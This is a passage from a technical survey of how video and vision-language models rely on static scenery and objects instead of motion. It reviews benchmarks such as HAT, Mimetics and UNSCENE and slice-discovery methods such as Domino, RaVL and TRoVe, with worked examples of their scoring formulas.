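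Zhou and colleagues gave InternVL3, an open family of video language models, an easier task with five options: the person's action, the background's action and three random actions. They also ran the other models on this version. Slow-Only is a video classifier with fixed labels.

| Model, five options | Person's action | Background's action | Any of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% | 8.8% |
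| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7% | 48.4% | 5.9% |

CLIP's background error is 15% with 400 labels and 54% with five, so a model tested on one version cannot be compared with a model tested on the other. CLIP and SigLIP2 also saw only the middle frame of each video, so for them the test sets scenery against posture rather than movement. Their low scores therefore cannot show that they ignored movement.

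Every model in the table named the background's action more often than the person's. The larger InternVL3 named the person's action five points more often than the smaller one, nearly all because it chose the three random options, which matched nothing in the video, less often. It chose the background's action about as often as the smaller model did.

InternVL3 did better with more frames, naming the person's action more often and the background's action less often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that temporal information helps the model focus on human motion. That is plausible, but extra frames also show more postures, and a test with the same frames in random order would be needed to separate the two explanations.

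GPT-4o mini chose the background's action 51% of the time when simply asked what action the person was performing, and 53% of the time when told to look only at the background. Either its ordinary answers already relied heavily on the background or it mostly ignored the instruction. Other wordings lowered the rate.

The averages combine very different rates for individual backgrounds. CLIP labeled the set of a weather forecast "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time, regardless of who was standing in front of it. The rate was 75% for scenes of decorating a Christmas tree and 68% for cleaning a toilet, but zero for the backgrounds of ballet, clarinet playing and foot washing. Zhou and colleagues explain that the error is most common where a background looks distinctive and nearly always comes with the same action. People play the clarinet in many kinds of places, so the setting does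 not identify the action. "Background" here means everything except the person, so the test does not separate an object such as the toilet from the bathroom around it.

### Mimes and unusual places

Some unedited videos show movements outside their usual surroundings. In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) collected 713 clips of people miming actions from 50 Kinetics classes and made sure that a human observer could recognise each one. In one clip, someone pretends to play the piano on a cloth-covered table. A convolutional video network classified the action as massaging a back, probably because the table looks like a massage table.

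This network was right on 74.5% of ordinary Kinetics videos and 8.6% of the mimed ones. It scored 4.5% on the 584 mimed clips in which neither the scene nor any object hinted at the action, and about 26% on the other 129, as calculated from the published totals. A second model, which used features from a body-pose detector, scored 12.7% without hints and about 22% with them. The first network, which used the whole image, therefore depended much more on objects and scenes.

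The fall from 74.5% to 8.6% overstates the effect of missing scenery, because miming also changes the movement. Mime artists exaggerate, and the network did worse on them (4.9%) than on other people (9.8%). Some Kinetics classes, such as eating different kinds of food, are also nearly impossible to tell apart without props. In another experiment, Weinzaepfel and Rogez kept the scenery and covered every person in Kinetics with grey, and the network still named the right action in 38.7% of the videos. The grey patches show where people were and roughly how they moved, but most of this accuracy must come from the surroundings.

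Newer models still often misclassify mimed actions. Zhou and colleagues report accuracies on Mimetics of 5.8% for CLIP and 4.6% for SigLIP2 when the models chose from 400 labels. With only five options, the larger InternVL3 model reached 66.6%, compared with 57.6% for Slow-Only and 46.8% for CLIP.

*MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNSCENE, a benchmark of 1,320 YouTube videos for testing video language models. In 719 of them, people do something unusual for the place, such as kicking a ball on a basketball court or boxing in a library. The other 601 show places with nobody in them. The tempting wrong answers came from GPT-4, which was given only the name of each scene and suggested actions that usually happen there. For the ball on the basketball court, its suggestions included dunking and dribbling.

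Each test consists of two yes-or-no questions, one about the true action and one about a tempting wrong one. The model has to answer both correctly, so random guessing would score 25% and always saying yes would score zero. Six video language models scored between 5.8% and 44.4% on actions in unusual places, and between 6.7% and 54.9% on empty places, where models sometimes described people skiing down a deserted mountain. MASH-VLM, which Bae and colleagues designed to separate scene information from movement information, scored highest on empty places but scored 38.4% on actions in unusual places, behind two of the older models.

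A low score on UNSCENE is weaker evidence of a static shortcut than a background error in a HAT video. A model that tends to answer yes will fail whatever the scenery, and Video-ChatGPT's 5.8% looks more like a result of this tendency than of relying on the scenery. UNSCENE also has no matching set of the same actions in their usual places, which would show how much of the difficulty comes from the place.

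### Objects that give away the movement

An object can predict an action just as a background can. If most of the drawers in the training videos are opening, a model may answer "opening" whenever it sees a drawer, even if someone is closing it. In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect using four movements and four objects. People moved a book, remote control, glass or bottle up or down, or pushed it left or right. In training, each movement appeared with only one object, in 40 clips. The test included 30 clips of each of the 12 movement-object pairs the model had not seen.

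Ahn and colleagues trained a version of CLIP with added parts for handling video. On the new pairs it recognised the objects well, but its accuracy on the movements was below the 25% expected from guessing. If the model had simply failed to learn the movements, it would have scored about 25%. The lower score is consistent with the model inferring the movement from the object, since it would then name the movement that went with that object in training, which is wrong for every new pair. A network with no pretraining showed the same pattern, so the training videos alone can produce the shortcut.

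Objects and movements rarely match so perfectly in practice. Ahn and colleagues therefore also studied Sth-com, a collection of 79,000 videos of people handling things, with 161 verbs and 248 objects. Only 12.8% of the possible combinations occur in it, and some of those are held back for testing. The researchers took a model's wrong answers on the held-back combinations and computed two shares:

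false seen prediction = share of these wrong answers that name a combination from training

false co-occurrence prediction = share of these wrong answers that name a frequent combination from training

In C2C, a leading method for recognising new combinations, built here on CLIP, false seen prediction rose from 53% to 63% during training, and false co-occurrence prediction rose from 26% to 29%. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over all combinations, fewer than 13% of them would be combinations from training. But the training combinations are also more plausible (people fold paper more often than they fold spoons), so a good model would also predict them somewhat more often.

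Other results point more clearly to how the model handles movement. C2C often confused opposite verbs, such as folding and unfolding, when the combination was new. Reversing the order of the frame features also barely changed its internal representation of the verb (cosine similarity 0.92). Its verb accuracy was 63.6% on combinations from training and 54.4% on new ones. When Ahn and colleagues replaced CLIP with InternVideo2, which was pretrained on video, these figures rose to 70.4% and 63.3%. Video pretraining therefore raised both scores but narrowed the nine-point gap between them by only about two points.

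### Nearly identical videos with opposite answers

All of these tests require someone to decide what counts as the action and what counts as a distraction. Pairs of nearly identical videos avoid part of this problem. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) presents 55,000 multiple-choice questions about physical events, assembled from nine sources that include first-person videos, robot recordings and intuitive physics experiments. Each question comes with two similar videos that require opposite answers, and a model earns credit only if it gets both right.

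A static cue that appears in both videos can't help a model pass the pair, even if nobody has thought of that cue. A model that relies on it gives the same answer twice and fails, while random guessing would pass 25% of pairs. People scored 92.9% and the best open model scored 40.2%. If that model gave the same answer to both videos in every pair it failed, it would still be right on half of those questions, and scoring each question separately would give it about 70%.

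The low score does not show that the model used a shortcut, since the model may have compared the videos and failed to detect the difference. The score also does not identify which feature any shortcut relied on. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) later used the same pairs to examine video encoders without a language model. It changed the task to judging whether a clip is physically plausible, so its scores do not replace those of Krojer and colleagues.

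### How much of the effect comes from the editing

Pasted videos look strange. The person's outline may be rough, the light may come from the wrong side, and in SCUBA the background stays still even when the original camera moved. A model that has never seen such videos may fail on them for reasons unrelated to scenery. The masks are also imperfect. For UCF101, Li and colleagues had only rectangular boxes around people, so the edited videos keep some of the original background, which would make a model look less dependent on the background than it is.

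The human check answers only part of this objection. It shows that the action is still visible, but people may be better than models at ignoring bad editing. Unedited videos are more informative, and Li and colleagues also tested their models on ARAS, a collection of real videos that show Kinetics actions in rare scenes. TSM scored 71.1% on ordinary videos, 57.9% on ARAS and 37.4% on SCUBA. UniformerV2 scored 87.8%, 82.0% and 68.5%. Both models lost far less accuracy in real rare scenes than on pasted backgrounds. Editing artefacts could account for much of the difference, but so could the choice of videos, since a rare scene, unlike a striped background, may still contain some of the usual props.

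The kind of mistake a model makes is better evidence than the size of the drop. CLIP named the background's action in 15% of the HAT videos, far more often than it would have if bad editing had merely confused it and scattered its wrong answers over the 399 other labels. Editing might still inflate this figure, because a badly cut-out person is harder to recognize and leaves the model with little except the scenery. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that HAT is synthetic and may not follow real-world trends.

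*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem by editing every video in the same way and changing only the background. The researchers recorded actors miming actions in a motion-capture studio and transferred their movements to a computer-generated character. They placed the character on a blank background, one that matched the action (a basketball court for a basketball shot) or one that did not (a living room). There were 86 mimed performances, and each question had four options.

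| | Blank background | Matching background | Mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 39.5% | 68.6% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 68.6% | 37.2% |
| People | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |

All six models in the study scored 29 to 42 points lower on mismatched backgrounds than on matching ones. The character, movement and method of pasting were the same, so the background's content must have caused the difference. Much of the gap comes from matching backgrounds helping the models, and using a basketball court as a hint is reasonable. Five of the six models also scored lower with a misleading background than with a blank one, which shows actual harm, but this effect is smaller and less certain. GPT-4o mini's loss of about five points, for example, amounts to four videos.

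The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, so the figures do not describe systems such as GPT-6 Astra. None of the experiments covers series of medical images. A person has an outline and is fairly easy to cut out of a video, but a slowly clearing pneumonia has no sharp edge separating it from the rest of the chest.

A more basic limit is that, except in the minimal pairs, the experimenter has to choose beforehand which possible shortcut to test, and it is usually a whole background. HAT can show that the background of a weather forecast misleads CLIP, but not whether the map or the studio lighting is responsible. Testing each possibility would require a new set of edited videos, and a feature that nobody thought of would never be tested. To find such a feature, a developer has to start from the model's mistakes.

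## Searching a model's errors for shared features

Running VideoCLIP-XL on a validation set produces a list of clips, each with its true label and the model's answer. Some of the misclassified clips may share a feature, such as trees, that nobody thought to look for. Slice discovery automatically searches for such groups of clips. It doesn't alter any videos, so it can show that trees and errors occur together but not that the trees cause the errors.

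People also search by hand, examining a model's mistakes and heat maps of the pixels that influenced each answer. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) warn in *Domino* that this is slow and invites confirmation bias. For example, someone who already suspects that a model relies on trees is likely to notice them in the images it gets wrong.

### What a search should find

Eyuboglu and colleagues define the problem formally. The inputs are a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples. The output is a set of slicing functions, each of which takes an example with its label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if it does not. A good slice has a high error rate:

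accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside the slice − ε

The user chooses the margin ε, which was 10 percentage points in the experiments. A good slice is also *coherent*, meaning its examples share something an expert in the field would recognise.

It is easy to meet either aim alone. A model has zero accuracy on the set of all its misclassified clips, but those clips may have nothing in common. The set of all clips with trees is coherent, but in the invented example from the first section, the trees-only rule is right on 500 of those 550 clips. The useful slice is the narrower set of clips that show people swinging near trees, so a search has to consider the true label as well as the picture.

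A search succeeds, on this definition, if for every real slice it returns some group that consists mostly of that slice:

P(example is in the real slice | example is in the returned group) > β

This test measures purity but not completeness, so a search that returned only ten of the 50 swinging clips with trees would pass. Ten clips are probably enough for a developer to recognize the pattern, but they don't show how common the failure is.

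### Clusters and mixtures

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced George, a method for finding groups within each class. George runs every example through the trained model and records the activations of the second-to-last layer, the numbers from which the final layer computes the answer. It compresses these numbers with UMAP, a technique meant to keep similar examples close together, and then clusters each class separately. Clips of swinging might split into playgrounds, ropes over water, and trees. The developer can then compare the model's accuracy across the clusters.

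George chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when examples are close to their own cluster and far from the next one. Standard clustering methods often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, and small groups frequently have the most errors. George therefore also splits the data into more clusters than the number with the best score, keeps the small groups that the first pass missed and filters out the spurious ones.

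Sohoni and colleagues give a good argument for searching the model's own activations. If two groups in a class have the same distribution of activations at the layer being searched, the model must be equally accurate on both, because its answer depends only on those activations. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the activations separate the groups to some degree. However, clustering the activations might still divide the images by a more prominent difference, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes.

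Domino looks for errors and similarity at the same time. It computes an embedding zᵢ for each example with CLIP or a similar model, then fits a *mixture model*, which assumes that every example came from one of several hidden slices. Each slice j has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels y and a typical mix of model answers ŷ. The fitting procedure looks for the slices that make the data most probable, by maximising

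ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

P(Sⱼ) is the share of examples in slice j. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and answers count compared with the embedding. As an invented example, suppose slices A and B are equally large, and a clip's embedding fits A 1,000 times better than B, while its label and answer together fit B three times better. At γ = 1, the clip fits A better by 333 to 1. At γ = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor of three becomes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the clip fits B better by 59 to 1. A large γ therefore produces slices with consistent errors whose pictures may have less in common, while a small γ produces slices with similar pictures whose errors may be less consistent.

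The exponent is there because a single measure of error can easily have too little influence among hundreds of embedding dimensions. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each example's loss to its embedding and clustering the result often failed for this reason.

Domino fits 25 slices and returns those where the mix of the model's answers differs most from the mix of true labels. This rule can miss a slice in which every answer is wrong. For example, if half of a slice were swinging clips classified as "climbing tree" and the other half were climbing clips classified as "swinging on something", the two mixes would match. Domino makes this less likely by starting each slice with examples that nearly all have the same true label and the same answer.

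Finally, Domino suggests a name for the slice. It averages the slice's embeddings, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For swinging clips near trees, the subtraction removes what swinging clips have in common, so the best match might be "forest". Domino needs only answers from the model, so it also works on closed models. However, it depends on a suitable embedding. CLIP represents X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained other embeddings on X-rays paired with the accompanying reports.

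### Directions and regions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction in CLIP's embedding space that leads from the model's successes to its errors. For each class they train a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups. Here the groups are the examples of that class that the model got right and those it got wrong. Each example receives a score:

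dᵢ = w · zᵢ + b

The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and b is a constant. A very negative score means an example closely resembles the errors. In a dataset of faces where most of the old people were men, the "old" faces with the most negative scores were women.

If the classifier can predict the model's errors on examples it hasn't seen, those errors probably have something in common. If it can't, the errors may have no pattern, or one too complicated for a flat boundary to capture. To describe a direction, Jain and colleagues take a general caption r, such as "a photo of a person swinging", and a more specific caption c that adds "near trees". They then compare w with (c − r)/‖c − r‖, which represents only the added detail.

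Because each class gets only one direction, two unrelated causes of error in the same class could blend together. Jain and colleagues also depart from George by using CLIP's embeddings instead of the model's own. They point out that a model may have memorised the few old women in its training data, which would make its embeddings of them a poor guide to old women in new pictures. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP had a much smaller advantage when the errors came from a correlation, presumably because a model that relies on a feature also represents it.

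George, Domino and Distilling Failures (Jain and colleagues) each treat a picture as a single unit. RaVL (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) divides each picture into regions. It computes an embedding for each region with the vision-language model being examined, then clusters the regions across the whole dataset. If the model associates butterflies with flowers, one cluster might contain flowers from pictures of many different animals.

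RaVL first computes an influence score for each cluster. For each class on which the model does worse when the cluster's feature is present, it takes the misclassified images that contain the feature and finds the region in each that best matches the model's wrong answer. The score is the share of these images in which that region belongs to the cluster, and RaVL discards clusters whose highest score for any class is below 0.25. A patch of leaves that the model matches to "climbing tree" is more likely to explain that wrong answer than a patch of sky in the same image, and counting errors alone would not distinguish the two.

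RaVL ranks the remaining clusters by how much accuracy changes when the feature is present:

G = Σ over classes of w × |accuracy with the feature − accuracy without it|

w = 2 × (the smaller of the two groups) / (both groups together)

In the invented example, the trees-only rule is wrong on all 50 swinging clips with trees and right on all 450 without them, an accuracy gap of 1. The weight is 2 × 50/500 = 0.2, so the swinging class contributes 0.2. The climbing class contributes nothing because every climbing clip has trees. If only five of the 500 swinging clips had trees, the score would be 0.02, even if the model got all five wrong. A feature that appeared in half of the clips and lowered accuracy by 10 points would score 0.1. The weighting guards against flukes, but it also gives rare features low scores even when the model fails on every clip that has them.

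### Two frames out of eight

A video adds another difficulty, since a static feature may be visible for only part of it. Suppose that someone is swinging in a playground and the camera briefly pans across some trees, so that two of the eight frames show trees. Let t be the embedding of a tree frame and b the embedding of a playground frame. For simplicity, both have length 1 and are perpendicular. A search that represents the clip by its average frame uses

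v = (2t + 6b)/8 = 0.25t + 0.75b

The cosine similarity of v is 0.32 with the tree frame and 0.95 with the playground frame. A second clip with the same two tree frames but six lakeside frames, again perpendicular to the rest, has a similarity of only 0.10 to the first, although trees may have caused the error in both. A third clip, from the same playground but without trees, has a similarity of 0.95 to the first. Clustering would group the clips by place and miss the trees. If trees appeared in four frames of each clip, the similarity between the playground and lakeside clips would be 0.50, and with trees in six it would be 0.90.

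Unlike CLIP, temporal models combine frames in more complicated ways than averaging. If a temporal model answers "climbing tree" because of two frames, it must give those frames considerable weight, so by Sohoni and colleagues' argument, its own embedding should preserve some trace of the trees. That trace is therefore likely to be most diluted when the search uses averaged embeddings from an outside model.

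A search can find the right videos without identifying which frames contain the shared feature. If it returns ten clips like the one in the playground, the developer has 80 frames to look at, and 60 of them show no trees. In the TRoVe paper, Varma and colleagues adapted George, Domino and Distilling Failures to sequences by ranking whole sequences and then listing the images of each in order. If the trees are in frames five and six, the first ten images on such a list are the whole first clip and the start of the second, and only two show trees. A pair of chest X-rays has only two images to check, but the developer still doesn't know whether the feature is in the earlier scan or the later one.

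Treating each frame as a separate example does not solve the problem by itself. The model made one error on the whole clip, so all eight frames would count as errors, including the six without trees. A better way may be to adapt RaVL's method, which groups image regions but measures accuracy on the whole images that contain them. For video, one could group frames and measure accuracy on the clips that contain them. However, RaVL's own tests used only single images.

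### What newer methods add

Recent methods mostly try to explain the errors more clearly. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that Domino and similar methods take their descriptions from a separate language or image-text model, which has no connection to how the examined model reached its answer. For one group of misclassified women's faces, Domino's explanation was "man" and another method's was "native".

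CB-SLICE avoids this by examining a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. A researcher can change one concept and see what happens to the answer. For a concept that the model considers present with probability ĉ, the score is

T = (1 − ĉ) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here ŷ is the original set of class probabilities, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the probabilities with the concept set to absent or present, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest scores on misclassified examples. It then clusters those examples by the model's confidence in each concept and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which examples belong to it.

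On Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which the background correlates with the type of bird, the water alone could not explain why the concept model mistook some land birds on water for waterbirds, though it is the usual explanation for such errors. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In one slice of its errors, it had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds. CB-SLICE can also separate errors in recognising a concept from errors in combining correctly recognised concepts. The second kind often involves rare combinations. The method's main limitation is that it needs a concept bottleneck model and good concept labels, which released video models generally don't have.

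GH-ESD, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, starts with written hypotheses. A language model suggests reasons why an object detector might fail, partly from general knowledge and partly from descriptions of regions in the dataset. A vision-language model then estimates how well each region fits each hypothesis. The match score compares the model's preference for "yes" and "no":

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

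GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as examples match it more closely. The hypothesis "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed this test, but one about very distant cars failed because the error rate had no consistent trend. The test is fairly lenient because it slides a window along the ranked examples and uses the steepest slope it finds, so a trend in one stretch of the data can be enough to pass. But a stricter version based on rank correlation gave nearly the same results.

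Zhang and colleagues also measured dilution within images, where correct detections in one part of a picture obscure a failure in another. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the top ten results were correct when the method examined individual faces, compared with six when it examined whole images.

SPELUNKA, which Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *SPELUNKA*, does without labels altogether. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts the objects, expressions and settings from the captions. The examined model then ranks the images for a query. For each extracted item e, the method computes

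Δ(e) = share of the top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

When Parent and colleagues had a model called AIMv2 rank faces for the word "good", smiling faces were overrepresented at the top. Such a query has no correct answer, so SPELUNKA finds associations rather than errors. A developer could use it to look for a link between trees and "climbing tree", but would then have to check whether the link causes errors.

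Captioning models also make errors, but these don't necessarily reverse the result. Suppose a captioner mentions trees in a fraction α of the images that have them and a fraction β of those that don't. The measured difference between the top-ranked images and the rest is then (α − β) times the true one, so its direction is right as long as α is greater than β. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 40 percentage points would be measured as 28. This assumes that the captioner is equally accurate on both groups, which may not hold if it shares the examined model's associations.

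*Concept circuits* come from the model's weights instead of its errors. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained a second network to imitate the internal calculations of a vision transformer, the architecture behind most current image encoders. The second network uses only a few features at a time, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as wheels or a grid. Its weights show how strongly each feature feeds into later ones. They multiplied the strength of each connection by how often both features are active together, which removes strong connections between features that are rarely active at the same time. They then compared connection strengths with these frequencies to flag possible shortcuts.

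In one experiment, disabling the ten most important features for each of 50 classes reduced CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while disabling random features did not reduce it. This is direct evidence that the model uses the important features, and searching its errors cannot provide such evidence. The experiment does not show that these features are shortcuts, since a model that recognises buses properly also relies on features such as wheels.

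The table lists what the creators of each method tested it on.

| Method | What it searches | Material in its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| George | Clusters within a class | Digits, birds, faces, skin lesions |
| Domino | Embeddings, labels and answers together | Photographs, chest X-rays, brain-wave recordings |
| Distilling Failures | One direction per class | Photographs, chest X-rays |
| RaVL | Regions of images | Digits, clothing, photographs, medical images |
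| CB-SLICE | Concepts inside the model | Digits, birds, faces, cats and dogs |
| GH-ESD | Written hypotheses about regions | Everyday scenes, roads, faces, birds |
| SPELUNKA | Items mentioned in captions | Faces, products, homes, emotional scenes |
| Concept circuits | Connections in the weights | Photographs |

None of these tests used video. The brain-wave recordings extend over time, but Domino reduced each 12-second recording to a single embedding. Varma and colleagues later tested George, Domino and Distilling Failures on short artificial sequences of a moving circle rather than real video, and all three did much worse than TRoVe.

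### Chance and missing examples

A search through many groups of clips will find some that have low accuracy by chance. Suppose a model is right on 80% of clips regardless of what they show. It has about a 3.3% chance of getting at least half of a random group of ten wrong, so this would happen in about 33 of 1,000 such groups without any common cause. Because people are good at seeing patterns, someone looking at the ten clips in one of these groups may well find something they share.

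A developer can guard against this by searching one half of the validation set and measuring accuracy on the other. Slicing functions make this possible because they apply to new examples. But splitting the data leaves fewer examples of rare features, which are already the hardest to find.

Some failures never occur in the validation set. To find them, *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing with text instead of images. Image and text embeddings in models like CLIP differ by a nearly constant offset, so a classifier trained on image embeddings often gives similar answers for text. The researchers could therefore compare its answers to "a photo of [a species]" and "a photo of [a species] on the ocean" without any pictures. This measures how much the ocean affects the answer, separately from how often the model is wrong.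 However, the method can only find features that a person or a prompt has already named. The embeddings of VideoCLIP, an older video model, have a similar offset, which suggests that the approach could extend to video, but Zhang and colleagues searched for errors only in still images.

### When the shared feature is not the cause

A feature can be common among a model's errors even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose that leaves sometimes hide the person on the swing.

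| Clips of swinging | Clips | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trees, person visible | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Trees, person visible | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Trees, person partly hidden | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The model is right on 60% of the clips with trees and 90% of those without them. The clips with trees are a coherent slice with a high error rate, so returning them counts as a success for the search. But when the person is visible, accuracy is the same with or without trees. A model that judged only by movement could have the accuracies in this table, and training it to ignore trees would not help.

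Examples can also be harder for other reasons. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish groups that are inherently difficult, because they resemble another class, from groups that are merely rare in the training data. Jain and colleagues showed the effect of rarity by removing most of the beavers from a training set of aquatic mammals. Their method correctly identified beavers as a weakness, but the cause was that the model had seen too few of them. Eyuboglu and colleagues add groups with unreliable labels, such as images from a scanner on which an automatic labelling rule fails. The clips of people somersaulting into swimming pools are a similar case, because "springboard diving" was a reasonable answer.

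A shortcut is more likely if the model repeatedly mislabels the difficult clips as "climbing tree" than if its wrong answers are spread over many labels. In the experiments with Domino, grouping examples by true label and the model's answer was better than the mixture model at finding errors caused by correlations. But when leaves hide the person, the trees may be the best evidence left in the clip, and a good model would also answer "climbing tree". To distinguish the two cases, a developer needs to know how the model responds to the trees themselves, which a record of its errors does not show.

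## Scoring static features by their errors and by the model's reliance

TRoVe, by Varma and colleagues, gives each static feature one score for its link to errors and another for the model's reliance on it, then adds the two. It groups single frames but measures accuracy on whole videos, so it can find a feature that appears in only two frames out of eight. It also tests how the model responds to those frames when nothing moves.

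The inputs are a trained model and a validation set with one label per sequence. Nobody has to mark which frames show trees.

### From videos to clusters of frames

TRoVe first splits every sequence into its images. A video encoder takes several frames as input, so TRoVe repeats each image to the length of the original sequence to make a *static sequence*. A video of eight frames yields eight static sequences, each showing one frame eight times. The model's vision encoder then computes an embedding for each static sequence. These embeddings can be compared with the text of the labels, just like the embedding of a normal video, but they contain no information about change over time because the frames in each static sequence are identical.

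Next, TRoVe clusters the embeddings of all frames with spherical K-means, which compares only their directions. The algorithm starts with K centres and assigns each frame to the centre with the highest cosine similarity. It then moves each centre to the average direction of its frames and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Ideally, one cluster contains frames that show trees and another contains frames that show babies. The clusters have no names, so a person has to look at the images in each one and decide what they share.

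To choose K, TRoVe tries several values and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette score. Let a be a frame's average distance to the other frames in its cluster, and b its average distance to the frames in the nearest other cluster. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A frame with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, and a frame halfway between two clusters scores zero. The range of K depends on the number of classes. On Kinetics400, Varma and colleagues tried 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 clusters. On a two-class task, judging from two chest X-rays whether pneumonia is improving or worsening, they tried every number from 4 to 11. They give no reason why a dataset with more labels should contain more visual features, and chest X-rays certainly vary in more than eleven ways. One cluster from this task combined opacities in both lungs, medical devices and low lung volumes, so a developer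 could not tell from the cluster alone which of these mattered.

### The two scores

TRoVe scores each cluster C separately for each class y. The error contribution score compares two groups of videos within the class:

ECS = accuracy on videos with no frame in C − accuracy on videos with at least one frame in C

It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the model does worse on videos with the feature.

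The static bias score uses only the videos of class y that the model got wrong. TRoVe takes their frames in cluster C, shows each one to the model as a static sequence, and records the probability of the wrong label that the model had given to the whole video:

SBS = (1/m) × Σ p(wrong label of the video | frame repeated)

Here m is the number of frames. If the model labeled a video of swinging "climbing tree", and gives that label a probability of 0.9 when it sees only a frozen frame of the tree from that video, the frame contributes 0.9. The score ranges from 0 to 1. TRoVe has already computed the embeddings of the static sequences for the clustering, so this step only requires comparing them with the label texts.

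Varma and colleagues argue that a temporal task, by definition, can't be solved without visual change, so a model that answers confidently without any change is probably relying on a static bias. TRoVe ranks the clusters for each class by their final score, ECS + SBS.

A video with six tree frames counts once in the ECS but six times in the SBS, so videos that show the feature for longer have more influence on the SBS.

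Before computing the SBS, TRoVe adjusts the model's confidence by *temperature scaling*, which chooses the softmax temperature τ that makes confidence match accuracy as closely as possible on labelled examples. Answers with a probability of 70% should then be right about 70% of the time. A higher τ lowers the model's confidence. With the similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 from the first section, "climbing tree" has a probability of 95% at τ = 0.01 but only 65% at τ = 0.05. Changing τ doesn't affect the order of the labels, so temperature scaling changes the SBS but not the ECS.

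For released models, Varma and colleagues excluded features with an ECS below 0.1 "and" an SBS no higher than random guessing, which is 0.0025 with 400 classes and 0.5 with two. Taken literally, this rule removes only features that fail both cut-offs. It would remove almost nothing on Kinetics400, because a model's wrong answer will nearly always get more than 0.25% of the probability. But TRoVe returned only 36 to 116 features per video model, from at least 800 clusters, so features probably had to pass both cut-offs.

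They also counted a Kinetics400 prediction as correct if the right label was among the model's five most probable answers. If the right label is "swinging on something" and a model ranks it second, behind "climbing tree", the video counts as correct. The ECS therefore misses any shortcut that only moves the right label from first place to second, even though someone who sees only the model's first answer would get a wrong one.

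### An earlier rule based on confidence

Li and colleagues had already used confident answers to still frames as a sign of static bias. They trained a separate network to name the action from a single frame and gave each frame a score:

frame confidence = highest probability of any label, given the frame

They kept the frames above a chosen percentile and mixed them into training videos to weaken the link between static cues and actions. To check whether the rule picked useful frames, they repeated the training with random frames and with the lowest-confidence frames. The table shows the share of test videos that the final model got right only when the person moved, so higher is better.

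| Frames used in training | TSM on HMDB51 | Swin-T on HMDB51 | TSM on UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 33.1% | 21.4% | 24.6% |
| Random | 31.2% | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| Least confident | 29.2% | 18.2% | 23.5% |

The most confident frames worked best, so the rule does find something relevant. But its advantage over random frames was small and almost vanished on UCF101. Li and colleagues explain that many UCF101 frames contain static cues, so a random choice picks up plenty of them.

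The results also depended on the network used to judge the frames. On HMDB51, TSM reached 33.1% when the single-frame network had the same architecture, and 30.5% or 31.6% with two other architectures. Li and colleagues suggest that networks with the same architecture tend to learn the same biases. This supports showing the frames to the model under examination, as TRoVe does.

The SBS also differs from the older rule in which frames and labels it counts. For example, the older rule would put a frame near the top of its ranking if it came from a climbing video that the model classified correctly, with a confidence of 0.9 in "climbing tree". The SBS would leave that frame out because there was no error. If the model misclassified a swinging video as "climbing tree", a frame from that video, shown alone, might get a probability of 0.7 for "having a picnic" and 0.1 for "climbing tree". The older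 rule would score the frame 0.7, while the SBS would score it 0.1 because the still frame does not reproduce the error. Varma and colleagues used the older rule as a baseline for TRoVe, and it came closest to TRoVe in their tests with planted biases.

### One class, three features

Suppose that a validation set has 40 videos of "swinging on something" and a model classifies 28 of them correctly. Trees appear in ten, of which the model gets four right. It gets 24 of the other 30 right, so

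ECS = 24/30 − 4/10 = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

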